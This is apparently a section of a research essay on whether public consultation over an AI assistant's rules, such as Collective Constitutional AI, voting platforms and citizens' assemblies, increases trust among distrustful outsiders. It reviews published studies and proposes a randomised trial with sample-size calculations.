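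Some evidence suggests that participation can improve a model. In Collective Constitutional AI, the model trained on the public's rules showed less stereotyping than the comparison model and was about as capable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) concludes that this result "points the way toward a more democratic and participatory kind of AI alignment". Huang and colleagues, who ran the study, call the participants' broad agreement crucial for legitimacy. They tested how the model answered but did not test whether people who had no say in its rules trusted it more.

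No published trial seems to have measured people's trust in an assistant after telling them that the public set its rules. The closest study is a survey of 101 people in *Beyond Preferences* (2026). About half compared two AI constitutions, produced by different algorithms, and said which they would prefer for themselves and for governing AI across the United States. The others judged individual principles. These answers are weak evidence about trust, because people can like a list of principles and still not believe that a company follows it.

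### What participants think of the process

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues tested a voting platform called Inclusive.AI on 114 Americans who used generative AI. Participants considered GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They discussed what they wanted from such descriptions, first with a chatbot and then in a group. Afterwards, they had 48 hours to vote on four options: keep the model as it was, have it give more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

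The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four voting systems. Two used weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote. The other two used quadratic voting, in which *n* votes for an option cost *n*² tokens, so four tokens buy two votes. Under each method, one group shared the tokens equally, and in the other a fifth of the people held 80% of them. On average, a member of that fifth had

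(80 / 20) / (20 / 80) = 16

times as many tokens as anyone else. With quadratic voting, spending them all on one option would give that person only four times as many votes.

The most popular option in all four groups was "more specific facts". Average ratings of the process ranged from 3.89 to 4.17 out of 5, and a group with unequal tokens gave the highest. Participants noticed the inequality, because those with equal tokens rated political equality about 0.8 points higher. But they were apparently willing to approve of an unequal vote, so their approval is weak evidence that a process is fair.

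Everyone in the experiment took part in the process, so the experiment can't show how outsiders would react. Only about 25 participants (22%) were Republicans. They felt more able than Democrats to help shape AI, which is promising, but Republicans who volunteer for such an exercise may be unusually open to it. People who trusted AI companies tended to see the process as more deliberative (a correlation of 0.44), so it may have appealed most to those who needed the least reassurance. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the votes, and Sharma and colleagues recommend government guidelines and audits to make sure they do.

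### When people lose the vote

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for acceptance of a decision by people who wanted a different one. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could increase this consent among 181 Americans from across the political spectrum.

Participants voted on whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, whether to use race and gender in hiring decisions, and whether to strongly favour domestic job applicants over foreign ones. The researchers arranged the results so that every participant saw their side lose each vote.

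The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI interview, an interactive map, both, or neither. About half had earlier spent 45 minutes telling the AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half saw the map, which arranged the people interviewed by how strongly a model predicted that each would support the proposal. Participants who saw the map had to open three profiles, ranging from low to high support, and could listen to recordings of those people explaining their experiences.

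Among people who had not done the interview, seeing the map raised trust in the decisions by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of them by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decisions rose by 0.34, although that result is less certain. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not clearly raise their trust. Among people who had done the interview, the map raised trust by only

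0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18

standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested, so they reacted worse when they lost. Consultation may therefore raise expectations that the result then disappoints.

The map's effect is more encouraging for a developer that wants to reach outsiders. The people who gained the most from the map had only voted, and it showed them who else had contributed and why. A developer could similarly publish recordings of participants, including those who lost, explaining the rules they wanted.

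But people who saw neither the map nor the interviewer got only a ballot and a result, so almost any explanation might have increased their trust. The groups had only 42 to 48 people each, and the decisions concerned employment, not AI. In a follow-up conversation, one participant who hadn't seen the map called the process "rigged". That suspicion was correct, because the researchers had fixed the results, and a process that won such people's trust without deserving it would be no improvement.

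### What outsiders make of citizens' assemblies

Research on citizens' assemblies provides better evidence about outsiders. In an assembly, randomly selected members of the public hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Ireland has held assemblies on subjects including abortion and same-sex marriage, and most Irish voters have at least heard of them.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week. They then told each participant about an invented decision that went against that participant's opinion. A third of participants read that no assembly had been involved, a third that the decision had followed an assembly's recommendation, and a third that it had gone against one. In each group, half read that parliament had made the final decision and half that voters had made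 it in a referendum.

The table shows the effects on two scales from 0 to 10. The first two rows compare decisions that involved an assembly with decisions that didn't, and the last compares a referendum with a vote in parliament.

| What people read | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision followed the assembly | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Final decision overruled the assembly | +0.45 | +0.14 |
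| Voters decided in a referendum | +1.49 | +1.17 |

An assembly therefore made losing easier to accept, but mainly when decision-makers followed its advice. The +0.14 could be due to chance. Every participant lost, so an assembly whose advice was followed had also disagreed with the participant. Opinions on basic income changed equally often in every group, which suggests that participants didn't accept the loss because the assembly had changed their minds.

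The most relevant finding for AI is that the assembly's benefits appeared almost entirely among people with little political trust, defined as those who rated their trust in politicians at 5 or lower out of 10. People with more trust in politicians judged the process equally fair with or without an assembly.

This suggests that participation can reassure distrustful outsiders, but the finding may not apply to AI. The Irish participants distrusted politicians, and an assembly gives some influence to people who aren't politicians. Someone who distrusts OpenAI may also distrust a consultation run by OpenAI, because the company controls it. An outside organiser might therefore be essential. The sample also underrepresented people with right-wing preferences, little education or little interest in politics, and 22% of participants couldn't correctly remember whether an assembly had been involved.

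In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) surveyed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland. They showed them pairs of invented assemblies that differed at random in nine features, such as size and power, and asked them to choose one from each pair. On average, people with low political trust thought assemblies slightly less suitable than other people did.

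Both findings can be true. Goldberg and colleagues asked what people thought of assemblies in general, while Germann and colleagues measured how much an assembly improved people's opinion of a particular decision. Someone who distrusts politicians may be unenthusiastic about assemblies and still prefer a decision that involved one. People who trust politicians may also have little room to become more satisfied.

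Goldberg and colleagues found that people who trusted their fellow citizens were also more supportive of assemblies. That trust is only weakly correlated with trust in politicians (0.22). A conservative who distrusts both OpenAI and the general public might therefore not care that a thousand people wrote the company's rules.

When choosing between assemblies, people in the three-country experiment also preferred random selection to volunteers, large groups to small ones, and clear majorities to narrow ones. They were more likely to choose an assembly whose conclusions matched their own opinion, so a good process doesn't stop people from favoring results they agree with.

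They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose an assembly that made binding decisions than one that advised elected officials. This may not justify a developer keeping final decisions for itself, because voters can remove elected officials but not OpenAI's executives. People who want an assembly to advise parliament may not want one that only advises a company.

Outsiders also care whether participants resemble them. The Loop's *How minipublics can help democracy* describes research on an assembly that considered whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. People prioritized including participants who shared their unionist or nationalist identity, the characteristic most relevant to the issue.

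When an assistant is accused of serving the left, the characteristic most relevant to representation is probably political. Collective Constitutional AI did not match its sample on party or religion, so a suspicious evangelical would have had little reason to think it properly represented people like her.

### Why a consultation might not persuade anyone

Distrustful people may not take part. Suppose a quarter of the population distrusts a developer, and these people accept its invitations a third as often as everyone else. Their share of participants would be

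(0.25 × 1/3) / (0.25 × 1/3 + 0.75) = 10%

Giving extra weight to the votes of distrustful participants has the same flaw as weighting a poll, since the few who agree to take part may be less distrustful than those who refuse. A developer would probably do better to get help running the process from an organisation that distrustful people already trust.

The organiser also chooses the questions. In the Inclusive.AI experiment, the researchers derived the four options from a pilot with 20 people. Participants could vote to keep the current model, but not to stop it from interpreting political debates. One participant in the losers' consent study wanted to choose which parts of a proposal should go ahead, not just vote yes or no. People may reasonably feel that someone made the most important decision before consulting them.

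Letting the developer choose the questions is a particular problem with contested topics. A developer could ask whether its assistant should be respectful, get overwhelming agreement, and announce that the public supports its rules. Someone who objects to how the assistant discusses transgender rights would not learn whether her objection had counted. The developer could avoid this by letting people from the distrustful community choose some of the questions and by publishing any it refused to ask.

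Even when participants choose good rules, the developer may ignore those rules, as governments often do with the recommendations of citizens' assemblies. Germann and colleagues report that the French government rejected 53% of the recommendations from its citizens' convention on climate and modified another 37%. They did not find that people were less satisfied when an assembly was overruled than when none was held. But their experiment covered a single decision, and they warn that repeatedly ignoring recommendations could cause a backlash.

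A developer that expects to reject most proposals should probably not advertise its consultation as a way for the public to decide. Calling it market research would be more honest. Participants could still provide useful information, and nobody would expect the company to follow a vote.

### Whether a company can consult its way to legitimacy

Abiri objects that no political community wrote the rules, and this would still be true if a company recruited participants well and followed every recommendation. Abiri argues that people accept law partly because their community can argue about what it means and change it. Anthropic's constitution came from a company, and calling it a constitution doesn't give it the same authority. Anthropic has acknowledged the problem, writing that "we wrote the constitution ourselves".

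Abiri mainly criticises rules that companies write alone, but much of the argument also applies to consultations that companies run. A thousand people chosen to resemble the American population have no authority from other Americans, who cannot remove them, and the company can decide never to consult them again. The problem may be worse for an international survey such as the one OpenAI ran in 19 countries in 2025, because its participants belong to no single political community that could authorise the rules.

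Abiri also warns that companies may use legal forms for show, including "ceremonies of consultation without voice". If people notice that a procedure changes nothing, it may reduce legitimacy. He wants credible representation, proceedings that outsiders can review, and a requirement that the institution adopting the rules accept each recommendation or justify departing from it.

His alternative is a public process with four stages. The government and others would first teach people about AI, and anyone could then propose ideas. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives would draft the rules, partly in private so they could compromise. Finally, the public would approve or reject the draft through a referendum or an elected body. The Irish results give this last stage some support, because a referendum increased acceptance more than an assembly did.

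People can distrust public institutions too. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Americans had even less confidence in the government on AI than in companies. An elected president, Trump, signed the order against "woke AI", but many Democrats probably didn't see it as an expression of their political community. If a narrow majority in Congress adopted an AI constitution, its opponents could react the same way. Abiri's argument is strongest where most people recognise the same institutions as legitimate, which may no longer be true of the United States on AI.

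The best defence of private consultation is that companies are choosing rules now and will keep doing so whether or not governments act. Asking the public is better than asking only employees, as long as the company is honest about what the consultation can achieve. The public may notice needs that staff missed, as it did when it asked for more attention to people with disabilities. A published record also lets critics see which proposals the company rejected.

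This reply is convincing about the quality of the rules but less so about legitimacy, because a company can make better decisions without gaining the right to make them. Still, a user can become less suspicious of ChatGPT without granting OpenAI that right. She may only need evidence that her opponents didn't write the rules by themselves. Researchers can test whether she sees a consultation as such evidence.

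### How to run the missing trial

The trial should include only people who already suspect capture. Researchers could identify them by asking separately whether a named assistant is accurate and whether it is politically controlled. They should include suspicious people on both the left and the right.

All participants would see the same answers from the assistant, including some they were likely to dislike. The researchers would randomly vary only the description of how its rules came about:

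| Group | Description of the rules |
|---|---|
| Staff | Company employees wrote them. |
| Company consultation | The company asked 1,000 members of the public for proposals and decided which to adopt. |
| Independent process | An outside body recruited 1,000 people, including many critics of the company. The company promised beforehand to adopt their proposals or publish its reasons for refusing. |

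The descriptions should be equally long, so that no group becomes more trusting just because it got a fuller explanation. The independent process differs from the company's consultation in who ran it and what the company promised. A fourth group, with an outside organiser but no promise, would show which difference mattered.

Each group needs 392 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, by the same formula as for the proposed repeat of the Leiden experiment. This is a sensible target, because the Irish assembly increased acceptance by 0.22 standard deviations when decision-makers followed its advice. The average effect on acceptance, including cases where they didn't, was 0.14, and detecting that would take 800 people per group.

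All 392 people in each group have to be distrustful. If researchers used an ordinary national sample and only a fifth of the people in it suspected capture, each group would contain about 78 distrustful people, and the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more among them. To fill three groups with distrustful people, the researchers would have to screen about 5,900 people, or twice as many if they wanted separate results for the left and the right.

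For the main outcomes, the researchers could adapt the Irish questions about whether the process was fair and how willing people were to accept the decision. They should also ask whether participants still think a hostile group controls the assistant. Participants could then pick which of several assistants to consult about a contested topic, since a choice would be more informative than another opinion.

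Some of the answers should contain factual errors. If the independent process also made people more willing to believe those answers, it would have made them less careful, and a developer should not want that kind of trust.

Researchers could begin with an invented company, since any description of a real one has to be true. But people would not already distrust an invented company, so the effect would probably be larger than OpenAI or Anthropic could expect. A convincing trial would need a developer to run a real consultation and let outsiders test how people react to it.

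If the independent process alone reduced suspicion, the developer would know it had to give up some control. If the company's own consultation did worse than rules written by staff, consulting people while remaining free to ignore them would be harmful. If the three groups responded alike, the developer would have little reason to expect a better rule-writing process to win these people over.

The researchers should contact participants again after a month and tell them about a recommendation the company refused, along with its reasons. Any developer that keeps a veto will eventually use it, so an approach that works only until the first refusal would be of little use.
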